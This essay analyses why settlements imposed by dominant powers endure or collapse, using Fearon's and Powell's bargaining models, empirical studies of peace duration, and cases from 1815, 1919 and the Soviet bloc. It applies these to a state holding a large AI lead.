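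Moscow could not enforce its terms everywhere. When Stalin expelled Yugoslavia from the bloc in 1948, he expected its leader, Tito, to fall. But Tito had his own army, and no Soviet troops were stationed in Yugoslavia. He stayed in power until he died in 1980.

The Soviet Union lost the will to enforce the terms before it lost the means. In December 1981, when the Solidarity trade union was challenging Poland's rulers, members of the Soviet leadership privately ruled out sending troops. One of them, Yuri Andropov, was ready to accept even a Solidarity government. Poland's own generals imposed martial law instead, and most Poles' belief that a Soviet invasion was still possible probably helped them.

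Mikhail Gorbachev removed that fear. In December 1988 he told the United Nations that every nation should be free to choose its own system, and announced that he would withdraw 50,000 soldiers from Eastern Europe. The following June, Solidarity won all but one of the seats it was allowed to contest in the Polish parliament. In August Poland got a prime minister from outside the communist party, and the Soviet Union did not intervene. By early 1990 communists had lost their monopoly of power in all six of the Soviet Union's Warsaw Pact allies, and in 1991 the remaining members dissolved the pact.

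The Soviet Union still had more than half a million troops in the region when this happened. It could have fought to keep its terms, though the consequences would have been terrible and its failing economy might not have sustained the fight for long. These terms ended while the Soviet Union still had military supremacy in the region, because its leaders were no longer willing to use it.

Soviet dominance still lasted more than forty years, partly because mutual deterrence kept the Western powers from coming to Hungary's aid. Some terms of the settlement have outlived Soviet power. Poland has never tried to recover the eastern lands that Stalin took from it, and the formerly German city of Königsberg, now Kaliningrad, is still Russian. The terms that collapsed were the ones that gave people in the region strong daily reasons to change them.

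### Why a strong state might limit its own power

In *After Victory*, Ikenberry tries to explain why the United States got a different result with its own allies. His argument starts with the winner of a major war, which suddenly has far more power than any other state. It can dominate the others by using its strength to win every dispute, abandon them and go home, or try to turn its temporary advantage into an order that they willingly support.

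The last choice is attractive because force is expensive and the leader's advantage may not last. But weaker states have reason to fear that the leader will bully or desert them, and they won't commit themselves until it has eased both fears. So the leader joins institutions that restrict how it can use its power, and in return the others accept rules that favour it. With those limits in place, a weaker state can lose a dispute over tariffs one year with less fear that the leader will go on to bully or desert it.

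The others still have to believe that the leader will keep its side of the bargain. Ikenberry thinks democracies are better at convincing them. Their politics are open, so foreign governments can see a change of policy coming and can lobby officials and legislators before it happens. Their institutions also become entangled with one another and harder to leave. He argues that the settlement of 1815 was limited because most of the states involved were not democracies.

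Ikenberry argues that a larger lead makes an institutional settlement easier to reach, which counts against the pessimistic view that a larger AI lead would make restraint less likely. He gives two reasons. A leader that is far ahead can give up gains today for a better position later, whereas one that is barely ahead may need every gain. And the weaker the other states are, the more they have to fear from domination or abandonment, so the more they will want rules. The United States had a much bigger lead in 1945 than in 1919, and between 1944 and 1951 it helped to found the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, the United Nations and NATO, and signed a security treaty with Japan.

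If this holds for AI, a state with a very large lead might be able to make a more durable settlement than one with a small lead. But the argument depends on two motives that AI could weaken. A leading state has good reason to lock in friendly rules if it expects its power to fade, but not if it expects AI to keep it ahead for good. It also has reason to avoid ruling by force because force is expensive, which may stop being true if machines can do the policing. Even in 1945, the United States was not powerful enough to do without its allies.

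Ikenberry admits that it is also puzzling why the weaker states would agree, since they might do better to wait for a better deal if they expect the leader to decline. The bargain would therefore be easiest to make when the leader worries about its decline more than the others count on it.

The argument also applies mainly to states on the same side. In a review of the book, the historian Roland points out that in Ikenberry's account the United States built two orders after 1945, one based on shared rules with its democratic allies and another to contain the communist states, which relied on traditional economic, political and military power. An AI settlement between the United States and China would be more like the second.

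### Did the rules hold the allies together, or the Russians?

Realists, who think power explains most of what states do, have a simpler account, in which the allies feared the Soviet Union and only the United States could protect them. Engelsberg Ideas' *World order* describes NATO as a hierarchical alliance in which the United States took responsibility for the security of subordinate states under its nuclear umbrella. It says the United States improvised this alliance in place of the order it had first planned.

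The first plan was closer to dominance by a few powers than to a club of democracies. According to Trachtenberg (2025) in *The Rules-Based International Order*, President Roosevelt told Molotov in May 1942 that the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and perhaps China would act as the world's policemen. Every other country, even France, would have to disarm. If a country threatened the peace, the policemen would blockade it and, if it still resisted, bomb it.

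Trachtenberg agrees with Ikenberry that NATO made the American commitment to Europe more solid, because a large alliance is harder to abandon than a single promise to West Germany would have been. But he does not think it restrained the United States. During the Berlin crisis that began in 1958, Washington planned with Britain and France outside NATO's structure. It was prepared to act alone if they would not join in, and had set up a separate American command in Europe for that purpose. As for the bargain, Trachtenberg doubts that most Europeans ever agreed to American leadership. In his view, when they deferred to Washington against their better judgement, they did so because they feared what it might do otherwise.

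Yet the Europeans could refuse American demands. In 1950 the United States threatened not to send combat troops unless its allies accepted its plan for rapidly rearming West Germany, but it had to change course when they resisted. In 1954 France refused to ratify the treaty for a European army that Eisenhower badly wanted. Trachtenberg attributes this to politics, since Washington could not build a counterweight to Soviet power without European cooperation. On his account, much of the restraint on the alliance's leader came from having a rival outside the alliance. An AI leader with no serious rival would lack that restraint.

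NATO did not weaken when the Cold War ended, though it should have if fear of the Soviet Union had held the allies together. It went on to admit former members of the Warsaw Pact. Germany and Japan, which might have begun to arm against the United States, did not. In *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order*, Ikenberry (1998) argued that the allies stayed together because of American restraint and the binding effect of institutions, which realists had overlooked. He also credits Western institutions with helping to end the Cold War on good terms, because Soviet leaders could accept a united Germany more easily if it was tied into NATO.

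Some realists replied that American power after 1991 was too great for anyone to balance against, and others that Washington used its wealth to win over its allies. Both explanations fit the allies' behaviour about as well as Ikenberry's does, so the test is less decisive than it looks. To tell the three explanations apart, we would want to see what happened when the United States stopped supporting the institutions while it was still strong.

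### The argument in 2025 and 2026

Something similar is happening now. Kagan (2026), in *America vs. the World*, declares the American-led order over and blames Washington for choosing to stop providing global security while it still had the means. Wertheim (2026), in *The End of Primacy Without Pain*, traces the change to a public that wants more attention paid to problems at home, even as the country's aims abroad have become more demanding.

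In February, Ikenberry told Maben (2026), in *John Ikenberry on whether the Liberal International Order can Survive Trump 2.0*, that he saw a collapse of the liberal international order as more likely than he did in 2018, because President Trump's second administration is actively trying to dismantle it. He still considers the institutions "very hard to kill". The United States cannot formally leave NATO without an act of Congress, although a president can hollow the alliance out, and countries such as Canada, Japan and South Korea have their own reasons to preserve international institutions.

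Ikenberry's answers to Maben also weaken a claim his theory relies on, that democracies make more credible promises. Other governments have seen American voters bring back a president who rejects the whole arrangement. Ikenberry said that polarised societies find it harder to make international commitments, and that Congress would have to take back some of the president's powers, including over tariffs, before others could trust the United States again.

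Trachtenberg worries less about losing the order because he credits the peace to the superpowers' understanding of 1963. He would rather return to the older kind of diplomacy that produced that understanding. *Can the Liberal Order Survive America's Retreat?* (2026) predicts something in between, a patchwork of overlapping regional orders with weakened global institutions at the centre.

Moscow's allies in Eastern Europe left when it stopped enforcing its terms in 1989, but as Washington has stepped back, its allies have so far mostly tried to keep the alliance while protecting themselves against Washington. In *Will American Power in Europe Run Out?* (2026), Besch and Varma find that Europeans are reducing their exposure to American politics wherever they can. In *Why NATO and the Transatlantic Bond Will Outlast Trump* (2026), published by the Council on Foreign Relations, the political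 scientist Charles Kupchan expects the alliance to endure because defence budgets are growing and both sides still share interests. Ikenberry's theory would explain why the allies want to stay, but so would the threat from Russia, which invaded Ukraine in 2022.

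## Why does a change in relative power unsettle an agreement?

Some terms that the victors fixed in 1945, such as Poland's western border, have outlived the power that imposed them, while others collapsed as soon as nobody would enforce them. A simple model of bargaining from James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) helps to explain the difference. The paper starts from the puzzle that two sides sometimes fight even though war destroys lives and property they could have kept. If both can see roughly how a war would end, they could sign similar terms in advance and avoid those losses.

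### The terms that neither side would fight to change

Suppose two states, A and B, both want a river valley whose total value is 1. A's share is x and B's is 1 − x. If they fight, A wins the whole valley with probability p and otherwise gets nothing. Whoever wins, the war inflicts losses of a on A and b on B, measured in the same units, so a loss of 0.1 equals a tenth of the valley's value.

On average, A can expect p − a from fighting. It has no reason to fight if its share in peacetime is at least that large, or x ≥ p − a. B wins with probability 1 − p, so it can expect 1 − p − b, and it has no reason to fight if 1 − x ≥ 1 − p − b. That is the same as x ≤ p + b. Neither side gains by fighting, then, as long as

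p − a ≤ x ≤ p + b.

Fearon calls this the bargaining range. Its width is a + b, the amount the two sides together save by not fighting, so a more expensive war leaves more divisions that both prefer to fighting. In his example, two people can split $100 by agreement, or each can pay $20 to fight for all of it with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

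The costs a and b are relative to the value of the prize. The same number of dead soldiers would make them very large in a war over an uninhabited island and quite small in a war over a capital city.

| Situation | A's chance of winning (p) | Cost to A (a) | Cost to B (b) | Shares for A that neither side would fight to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rivals | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
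| Mutual deterrence | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | any |
| Decisive lead for A | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.97 to 1 |
| Better odds for A, but war still ruinous | 0.98 | 1 | 1 | any |

Ordinary rivals can keep an even split as long as they stay evenly matched. But if A's chance of winning rises to 0.65, the splits that both sides prefer to war give A between 0.55 and 0.75 of the valley. A can now expect more from a war than from its half, so the agreement no longer holds. War need not follow, because B would rather give up another twentieth of the valley than fight. A can probably get a revision just by threatening war.

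Under mutual deterrence, each side can expect 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 from a war. That is worse than losing the entire valley, so neither side would start a war over any division of it.

With a decisive lead, A can expect 0.97 from fighting and will accept nothing less. B can expect 0.02 − 0.3 = −0.28, so it would hand over everything to avoid a war. An even split that had lasted for decades would end as soon as A chose to use its advantage.

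In the last row, A is just as likely to win as it is with a decisive lead, but it can expect only 0.98 − 1 = −0.02 from a war, so better odds alone would not give it a reason to start one. An AI lead would also have to limit the damage A would suffer, which against a nuclear-armed rival means disarming the rival or blocking its retaliation. In his chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Fearon argues that even a state with AI as able as people would find it extremely hard to escape the threat to its cities.

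### How deterrence can inherit a dictated settlement

Suppose A does gain a decisive lead and uses it to take 0.97 of the valley. Some years later B catches up, and A's chance of winning a war falls back to 0.5. A has no complaint about the terms, so whether they last depends on B.

If a war would do only 0.1 of damage to B, B can expect 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 from fighting, compared with the 0.03 it has now. It will demand a new settlement and be ready to fight for one. If a war would do 1 of damage to B, it can expect −0.5, so it's better off keeping its 0.03. In this second case, mutual deterrence now protects the terms that A dictated when B could not resist. So a settlement can rest on dominance when the leader makes it and on deterrence later, with the same terms.

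A would have to prepare for this before its lead was gone. At the decisive-lead cost of 0.3, B would accept the terms only until its chance of winning reached about a third. Once the odds were even, the cost would have to be at least 0.47. A therefore needs to keep the ability to hurt B badly after it can no longer defeat B. In practice that probably means a secure nuclear force, or whatever has replaced one by then.

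Kaliningrad somewhat resembles a settlement imposed through dominance and later protected by deterrence. The Soviet Union took the city from a defeated Germany, and Russian nuclear weapons now protect it. But no German government seems to want it back, so deterrence may not have been needed to keep it.

### Why a declining side might fight at once

A state that expects its relative power to decline has to consider future terms as well as today's. Suppose that the valley yields 1 in each of ten periods, or 10 in all, and that the winner of a war keeps it until the end. One side has an even chance of winning now but will have only a 5% chance from the second period on. A war would reduce its total payoff by 0.2 and its rising rival's by 0.02.

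If the declining side fights at once, it can expect 0.5 × 10 − 0.2 = 4.8. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a way to work out the most that it could get from peace:

- In the first period, the rival can give up the whole yield, which is 1.
- The other nine periods yield 9. By then the rival would win a war 95% of the time, so it could expect 0.95 × 9 − 0.02 = 8.53 from fighting and would never settle for less.
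- That leaves at most 9 − 8.53 = 0.47 for the declining side, and 1.47 over all ten periods.

Since 4.8 is much more than 1.47, the declining side attacks. Yet both sides would do better by splitting the yield evenly for all ten periods. Each would get 5, whereas a war now would give the declining side an expected 4.8 and the rival 4.98. The rival might offer that deal sincerely, but the declining side knows that from the second period on the rival could get far more by breaking it. This is a commitment problem, a failure to reach or keep an agreement because one side will later have the power and the motive to break it.

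Fearon stresses that the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept when its rival is stronger, even if it does not fear an invasion. He reads the 1991 war over Kuwait this way. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but controlling so much more oil would have given it a great deal of leverage over the United States, which relied on oil.

Fearon's main example is 1914. German leaders believed that Russia's army was growing dangerously strong. Even if Russia never attacked, it would be able to push harder in the Balkans, which might break up Germany's ally, Austria-Hungary. Russia could have promised to hold back there, but nobody could have enforced the promise, so it was hardly worth making. Fearon thinks this reasoning made German leaders more willing to risk war, but he doesn't think it caused the war by itself, since they seem to have hoped at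 first that Russia would give way.

The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. Suppose that the declining side's chance of winning fell by five percentage points each period, from 50% in the first to 5% in the tenth. Fighting at once would still be worth 4.8 to the declining side. But because the rival would win a war in the second period only 55% of the time, it could credibly promise up to 5.07 in all, so peace would be possible in the first period and every later one. Powell's general rule is that bargaining fails when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than what the two sides together would save by not fighting. For most of history, such shifts took years or decades. If AI progress speeds up as much as some forecasts suggest, they might take months.

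*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies Powell's reasoning to a United States that is about to gain a large AI lead. A penalty for breaking its word that looks severe today may look trivial once AI has made the country much richer and stronger. The leader would have many other ways to signal good intentions, but most have the same problem.

### Raising the cost of war

If the declining side's expected losses from war rise from 0.2 to 8, fighting at once is worth 5 − 8 = −3. That is worse than getting nothing for ten periods, so the declining side would choose peace. This is the strongest reason to expect nuclear weapons to discourage a preventive war over AI, however fast the balance shifted.

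But if only the declining side faced heavy losses from war, the two sides would stay at peace without keeping to the agreed terms. The rival, which would still lose only 0.02 by fighting, could demand the whole valley in the second period and get it. If the rival would also lose 8, it could expect only 8.55 − 8 = 0.55 from fighting in the second period. It would then prefer an even split to war, and its promise to keep one would be much easier to believe. The declining side therefore needs its own means of retaliation partly to make its rival's promises credible.

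The cost deters an attack only if it comes from fighting, not from something that may happen anyway. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models a race to deploy very capable AI in which a failure would ruin both sides, no matter who caused it. The cost of ruin counts equally against going first and against waiting, so it cancels out, and a worse catastrophe deters neither side. The same would be true in the valley. If a disaster costing 8 threatened the declining side whether it fought or not, fighting would be worth 4.8 − 8 = −3.2 and peace at most 1.47 − 8 = −6.53, so it would still attack. Tan's result assumes that a side cannot reduce the danger by holding back, because its rival will go ahead regardless. If one side's restraint does make disaster less likely, the cost no longer cancels out.

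### Surprise attacks and dangerous concessions

Powell finds the same mechanism behind two other ways in which peace can fail.

A large advantage from striking first can leave no terms that both sides would keep. If war would bring each of the ordinary rivals losses worth 0.1 of the valley, and whichever side attacks first wins 65% of the time, each side needs at least 0.65 − 0.1 = 0.55 of the valley to give up a surprise attack. Together they need 1.1, which is more than the whole valley, and a state that waits risks being attacked first. If each side's losses were instead worth the whole valley, even a guaranteed win would gain the attacker nothing. This is one reason to worry about AI tools that could disable an opponent's forces without warning, since they might both improve the attacker's odds and reduce its losses.

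The terms of a settlement can also change the balance of power. In 1939 Stalin demanded that Finland give up some small islands, which he seems to have considered necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused and fought the Winter War instead, largely because, as Fearon notes, they thought he would use the islands to press for more. An AI settlement could easily raise the same fear. If the leader told its rival to close its largest data centres, the rival would lose some of its ability to resist the next demand by complying.

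According to Powell, Fearon later showed that two sides can trade away even strategic territory without a war, so long as each concession changes the odds only slightly. The danger comes from a single concession, such as a mountain pass, that changes them a lot. Chips might be easier to hand over in small steps than a mountain pass, although some threshold in computing power could matter just as much.

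### When the two sides disagree about the odds

In the model, both sides know p, a and b. If both people in the $100 example felt sure of winning, each would hold out for $80 and they could not agree. Something like this happened before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his side had a 50% chance of winning if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. But Fearon points out that Japan could not have convinced the Russians just by telling them this, and that explaining its plan of attack would have spoiled it.

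AI may make such disagreements more common. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) observes that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that current tests of its abilities are imprecise. A state might also enter a crisis without knowing that its opponent had already broken into its networks. Both sides could therefore expect to win, and each might think a settlement that reflected the true balance of power was unfair.

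Even perfect knowledge of the circumstances might not let anyone predict a particular war. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that chance partly determines whether war breaks out in a given case.

The losses from a war are uncertain too, and their weight depends on what is at stake. Mutual deterrence protected the dictated terms because B would lose as much in a war as the whole valley was worth. But suppose B came to see the terms as a threat to its survival and valued escaping them at ten times the valley. The same destruction would then amount to only 0.1 of what was at stake, and the terms would collapse. Patell and Guest make a similar point when they warn that governments might accept a risk of nuclear war to avoid an existential threat to their sovereignty. A leader that wants deterrence to preserve its terms one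 day therefore has reason to leave its rival secure in its own territory.

### Threats of mutual ruin

The claim that any division holds under mutual deterrence means only that neither side would choose to start an all-out war. Either side might still try to take some of the other's share. If B seized a twentieth of the valley from A overnight, A would lose 0.05 by letting it go and far more by fighting a nuclear war. Knowing this, B might not believe A's threat to retaliate.

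Rivals can still put pressure on each other through brinkmanship, letting a crisis grow more dangerous to see who backs down first. Thomas Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance. It works because the crisis might get out of hand without either leader deciding to destroy the world. Kennedy and Khrushchev both thought this had nearly happened over Cuba.

The valley can show who is likely to back down. Suppose A holds 0.97 under mutual deterrence, B starts a crisis to get 0.05 more, and war is worth −0.5 to each side. A would lose 1.47 in a war, so it should refuse to give way only if it thinks the risk of war is below 0.05/1.47, or about 3%. B would have 0.08 if it succeeded, so it would lose 0.58 in a war. It should press on if it thinks the risk is below 0.05/0.58, or nearly 9%. With an even split, both would tolerate a risk of about 5%.

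So the more lopsided the terms a leader dictates, the more vulnerable they may be to brinkmanship after its rival catches up, because the rival has less to lose. States often seem to care more about keeping what they have than about gaining the same amount, which would help A. The West, for example, did hold on to Berlin. Still, this vulnerability weakens the case for expecting deterrence to preserve whatever terms are in place when it begins, and would give a far-sighted leader a selfish reason to take less than 0.97.

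Military strength can matter in a nuclear crisis even when nobody can win a nuclear war. According to *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015), standard accounts of brinkmanship give the military balance almost no role. The paper adds a trade-off that leaders have faced in some real crises: using more force can put more pressure on an opponent, but it also raises the risk of disaster. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* also considers states that are willing to fight a conventional war over an asset even though the war might escalate by accident.

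An AI lead could help a state fight such limited wars. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that a state can coerce a nuclear-armed opponent by threatening limited conventional success, and that one condition is having a military option that can succeed without escalating further than the state wants. Drones that could take an island in a few hours with little loss of life might be such an option. The leading state could then revise the settlement one island at a time without ever testing its rival's second-strike capability.

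### The price of keeping up deterrence

Fearon's model includes a cost of fighting but no cost of arming. Powell adds the cost of arms and finds that a state may prefer war to an endless military burden, even if its deterrent works. He quotes a 1953 letter in which Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might "either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". The United States paid for deterrence for almost four more decades without either outcome, but the worry would return if rivals in AI had to rebuild their defences every few months to keep up with each other.

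### Domestic politics and legitimacy

Fearon treats each state as a single actor and sets aside leaders who enjoy the benefits of a war while others pay for it. Powell relaxes this assumption by dividing one state into two factions. If winning a war would help the faction in power keep office, that faction may reject a settlement that would leave the country as a whole better off. Its rivals at home could promise to look after it if it lost office, but it has no reason to believe them. Domestic change can also make a state less demanding, as it did when Soviet leaders stopped enforcing their terms in Eastern Europe.

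The valley has a fixed value and both sides can divide it as finely as they like, but people don't think about every dispute that way. The immediate quarrel before the Franco-Prussian War of 1870 was over which prince should take the Spanish throne. Fearon notes that probably nobody considered letting the two candidates take turns, because a rotating monarchy would have been unthinkable at home. Powell replies to scholars of such disputes that even an indivisible prize can be awarded by lottery, which is less destructive than a war. He is right, but a government that lost a holy city in a lottery might fall within days.

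The model also leaves out whether people think the terms are fair. A share of 0.03 has the same value in the model whether B's people see it as a reasonable border or as a theft. If they come to accept it, the terms may survive without any deterrence, as Poland's western border has. If they continue to resent it, their leaders may take risks that the arithmetic does not justify.

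## Have settlements imposed by a dominant side lasted?

The bargaining model predicts that dictated terms will come under pressure once the losing side recovers, unless another war would still ruin that side. Political scientists have tested parts of this prediction against two centuries of wars. Several have found that peace lasts longer when one side imposes the terms than when the two sides negotiate them. But victors often stay strong long after imposing their terms, so these findings may show only that imposed terms hold while the victor remains dominant.

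### Peace between states

Most of these studies use survival analysis, a method medical researchers use to compare how long patients live after different treatments. The studies measure the time from when two states stop fighting until they fight each other again, if they do. They then estimate how much each feature of the settlement raises or lowers the yearly risk that peace will fail.

In *The Precarious Nature of Peace* (1999), Suzanne Werner studied wars between states from 1816 to 1992. She found that former enemies were more likely to fight again after their relative power had shifted, roughly as we would expect from bargaining theory.

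In *Sowing the Seeds of Conflict* (2003), Paul Senese and Stephen Quackenbush examined roughly 2,500 settlements of disputes between 1816 and 1992 in which one state had threatened, displayed or used force against another. Peace lasted longest when one side had imposed the terms. Their explanation was that an imposed settlement leaves the winner content, so only the loser needs deterring. A negotiated compromise may leave both sides wanting more, so each has to deter the other and peace can fail in more ways. The pattern also holds in records of 2,973 disputes that run to 2001, in which it made no significant difference who had won.

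This counts against the assumption that a balanced settlement must last longer. However, many of the disputes in these records were minor, such as the seizure of a fishing boat, and a state may accept imposed terms on fishing rights much more readily than on its army or borders.

The content of an agreement may matter too. In *Scraps of Paper?*, Fortna (2003) studied cease-fires in wars between states after 1945 and found that stronger agreements made peace last longer, even after allowing for how decisive the victory was and the relative strength of the two sides. The measures that affected its duration included demilitarised zones, explicit guarantees from outside powers, peacekeepers and joint commissions to resolve disputes.

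Werner and Yuen (2005) replied in *Making and Keeping Peace* that such measures will often fail if one side believes another war would bring it better terms. They found that cease-fires were significantly more likely to collapse when outsiders had pressured the two sides to stop fighting. Peace was more likely to last after a war in which one side had consistently won the battles, presumably because both sides could then see what terms their relative strength would support.

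In *Ensuring Peace* (2008), Lo, Hashimoto and Reiter expanded Fortna's data to cover every period of peace after a war between states from 1914 to 2001. They found that the strength of the agreement had almost no effect on how long peace lasted. Peace lasted longer when the war ended with a foreign power replacing the loser's government. This benefit faded over time if the new rulers were puppets, but not if the new government was a democracy.

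The result for democracies is the most encouraging for a victor that wants its terms to outlast its power, because it suggests that the losing country may come to want those terms too. But there are few cases of imposed democracy, and the best known are West Germany, Japan and Italy, which all became American allies and still have American troops on their soil. They therefore provide little evidence of what happens once the victor's power has gone.

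In E-International Relations' *The Poisoned Chalice of Foreign Imposed Regime Change*, Dan Reiter, one of the three researchers, described regime change as a more reliable way to keep the peace than sending peacekeepers, and considered Afghanistan and Iraq further support for the finding. The Taliban, whom American-led forces had driven from power in 2001, retook Kabul in August 2021 as the last American troops were leaving. This ended the government that the United States had supported for twenty years, but it need not count as a failure in the narrow sense these studies use, because Afghanistan and the United States have not gone back to war.

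### Victories and negotiated endings in civil wars

The winner of a civil war often comes closer to full dominance than the winner of a war between states, because it takes over the country's army, police and courts. Toft (2010), in *Ending Civil Wars*, collected 137 civil wars fought between 1940 and 2007, each with an average of at least 1,000 battle deaths a year, and compared how often they restarted after different endings:

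| How the war ended | Number of wars | Number that restarted | Share that restarted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government victory | 48 | 8 | 17% |
| Rebel victory | 33 | 2 | 6% |
| Negotiated settlement | 23 | 5 | 22% |
| Cease-fire or stalemate | 13 | 4 | 31% |

Of the wars that ended in either kind of victory, 12% restarted, about half the rate for negotiated settlements. After accounting for deaths, the intensity of the fighting, and whether the war was about territory or about ethnic or religious identity, Toft found that victory lowered the chance of another war by 24 percentage points compared with all other endings, and a negotiated settlement raised it by 27.

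Toft thinks that a lasting peace needs both rewards for keeping it and a credible threat to punish anyone who breaks it. She thinks negotiators since the end of the Cold War have offered plenty of rewards but neglected the threat.

These percentages rest on very few cases. The five negotiated settlements that failed were in Angola, Iraq, Lebanon, the Philippines and Sudan. If two of the five had held, the failure rate would have been 13%, about the same as for victories. When Toft also accounted for each country's average income before the war, negotiated settlements and rebel victories no longer had a statistically significant effect, although the income figures were missing for more than half of the wars.

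Rebel victories also accounted for most of the advantage of victory. Government victories on their own did not have a significant effect. A government that defeats a rebellion was often the stronger side all along, so it is probably the closer match for a state with a large AI lead. Rebels who beat a better-armed government may have succeeded partly because many people supported them, and that support would help them keep the peace afterwards.

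Other researchers have reached different conclusions about negotiation. Michael Doyle and Nicholas Sambanis found that settlements helped former enemies build peace, though Toft points out that they measured the quality of the peace rather than its length. Badran argues that agreements should not all be treated alike. In Badran's study of periods of peace after civil conflicts between 1946 and 2010, agreements designed to deal with every obstacle to cooperation did more to prevent renewed fighting than any other way of ending a conflict. Still, two sides that already want peace may find it easier to write a careful agreement, so their motives may explain some of the apparent effect of its design.

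In *Why Peace endures*, Caplan and Hoeffler (2017) examined 205 periods of peace since 1990. Like Toft, they found that negotiated settlements were more likely to break down than military victories. But they found it difficult to explain with statistics why peace lasts in some countries and not others.

### Why an imposed peace may look safer than it is

Victors choose when to impose terms, and they can usually do so only when the loser is too weak to refuse. Suppose war resumes after 10% of crushing victories and 30% of stalemates, whatever the terms. If victors dictate the terms after crushing victories and the two sides negotiate them after stalemates, imposed settlements will fail a third as often as negotiated ones, even though the terms make no difference. Researchers try to correct for this by comparing wars with similar balances of power, but their measures of power are rough.

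The studies also treat a peace as lasting until fighting resumes, even if its terms have changed by then. By that standard, the 1919 peace between France and Germany lasted twenty years. But by 1936 Germany had broken the treaty's main military restrictions without fighting France. A state that wants to know whether its border or arms limits will survive would learn little from the length of that peace.

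Some of the most important cases are also missing. Datasets of this kind often stop counting a country as a state while foreigners occupy it, so Germany and Japan can drop out in 1945, when the victors imposed unusually thorough settlements on them.

We would most like to know how long imposed terms survive after the victor loses its superiority. Werner's work on shifts in relative power comes closest to an answer, and Lo and colleagues also allowed for later changes in the balance of power. But none of these studies measures how long imposed terms lasted from the day the superiority ended, so we have to look at particular settlements.

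### Who kept the peace after 1815?

Britain, Russia, Austria and Prussia defeated Napoleon in 1814 and gave France fairly mild terms. He escaped from exile and took power again the next year, so after Waterloo the victors imposed stricter terms. France lost more territory and had to pay 700 million francs and support an occupying army of up to 150,000 men for as long as five years. The allies ended the occupation early, in 1818, and admitted France to their meetings. The powers had also redrawn many of the borders in the rest of Europe at the Congress of Vienna. No two great powers fought each other again until the Crimean War, almost forty years after Waterloo.

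One common explanation for why the Vienna settlement lasted is that the powers balanced each other. Diplomats at Vienna often talked about equilibrium and sometimes acted on it. Russia wanted most of Poland and Prussia wanted all of Saxony, so in January 1815 Britain and Austria signed a secret alliance with defeated France to resist them. Prussia settled for part of Saxony.

The historian Paul Schroeder rejected this explanation in *Did the Vienna Settlement Rest on a Balance of Power?* (1992). He argued that Britain and Russia were far stronger and safer than the other great powers. Britain had the largest navy and empire and the most advanced economy, while Russia had a huge army and more land than any invader could hold, as Napoleon's failed invasion had shown. Even together, Austria, Prussia and France could hardly have threatened either of them. In Schroeder's view, the peace lasted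 because the two strongest powers mostly showed restraint, and because the settlement gave each of the others rights and a status that it valued.

Enno Kraehe replied that Britain and Russia had balanced each other. If so, Europe after 1815 was more like Europe after 1945, with two leading powers that could each prevent the other from rewriting the settlement alone. In both cases, it's hard to tell whether each power held back willingly or out of caution about the other.

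Later events show more clearly how much the settlement in central Europe depended on Russia. In 1849 Tsar Nicholas I sent a large army to help Austria crush a Hungarian revolution, and the next year he backed Austria when Prussia tried to unite the northern German states under its leadership. But in 1856 Russia lost the Crimean War to Britain and France. It resented Austria for siding with them, and it stopped defending the Vienna terms. France and Sardinia defeated Austria in 1859, and Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1871. Within fifteen years of Russia's defeat, Italy and Germany were united and little was left of the map the Congress had drawn for them.

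Prussia had also grown much stronger since 1815, so Russia's withdrawal can't be the only cause. The terms imposed on Russia after the Crimean War are a simpler example. The victors had forbidden it to keep a war fleet in the Black Sea. In October 1870, while France was losing to Prussia, Russia announced that it would no longer obey this rule. Britain protested but would not fight over it alone, and the following March a conference in London accepted the change. The restriction had lasted fourteen years, until the countries that imposed it could no longer act together.

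Some of the 1815 terms did not need such protection. The powers recognised Switzerland's permanent neutrality that November, and it has survived the decline of every state that signed. The Swiss wanted to be neutral, and their neighbours have usually found it convenient.

### How the terms of 1919 lapsed

The Treaty of Versailles put much stricter limits on Germany. Germany could have an army of no more than 100,000 men and no tanks, military aircraft or submarines. It could not keep troops or build fortifications in the Rhineland, west of the Rhine, or within 50 kilometres east of the river. Allied troops would occupy the west bank for up to fifteen years, and Allied inspectors would check that Germany disarmed.

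The victors lost much of their ability to enforce these terms almost at once. Britain and the United States had promised to defend France if Germany attacked, but the American Senate rejected the Versailles treaty and never approved the guarantee. Britain had made its promise conditional on the American one, so both lapsed. Germany still had about 20 million more people than France and the potential to become much stronger. France had needed allies to win the war and would probably need them to enforce the terms.

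In January 1923 France, with only Belgium's help, occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, after Germany fell behind on its reparations. The German government printed money to pay workers to strike, and its currency collapsed. Germany gave up the resistance that September, but France had strained its own finances and annoyed Britain and the United States. The next year France accepted a new reparations plan drawn up largely by American and British bankers. By August 1925 it had left the Ruhr, and it never again used force alone to make Germany comply.

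Enforcement then weakened step by step, all before Hitler took power in January 1933. Germany trained pilots and tank crews secretly in the Soviet Union. The Allied inspectors left in early 1927, despite reporting that Germany had not fully disarmed. The last occupation troops left the Rhineland in June 1930, five years early. The creditors all but cancelled reparations in 1932, and that December Britain, France and Italy accepted in principle that Germany should have equal rights in armaments.

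Hitler went much further in March 1935, when he announced that Germany had an air force and would bring back conscription, with a planned army of 36 divisions. Britain, France and Italy condemned this, but three months later Britain signed an agreement that let Germany build a navy 35% as large as Britain's, far beyond the limits of the Treaty of Versailles.

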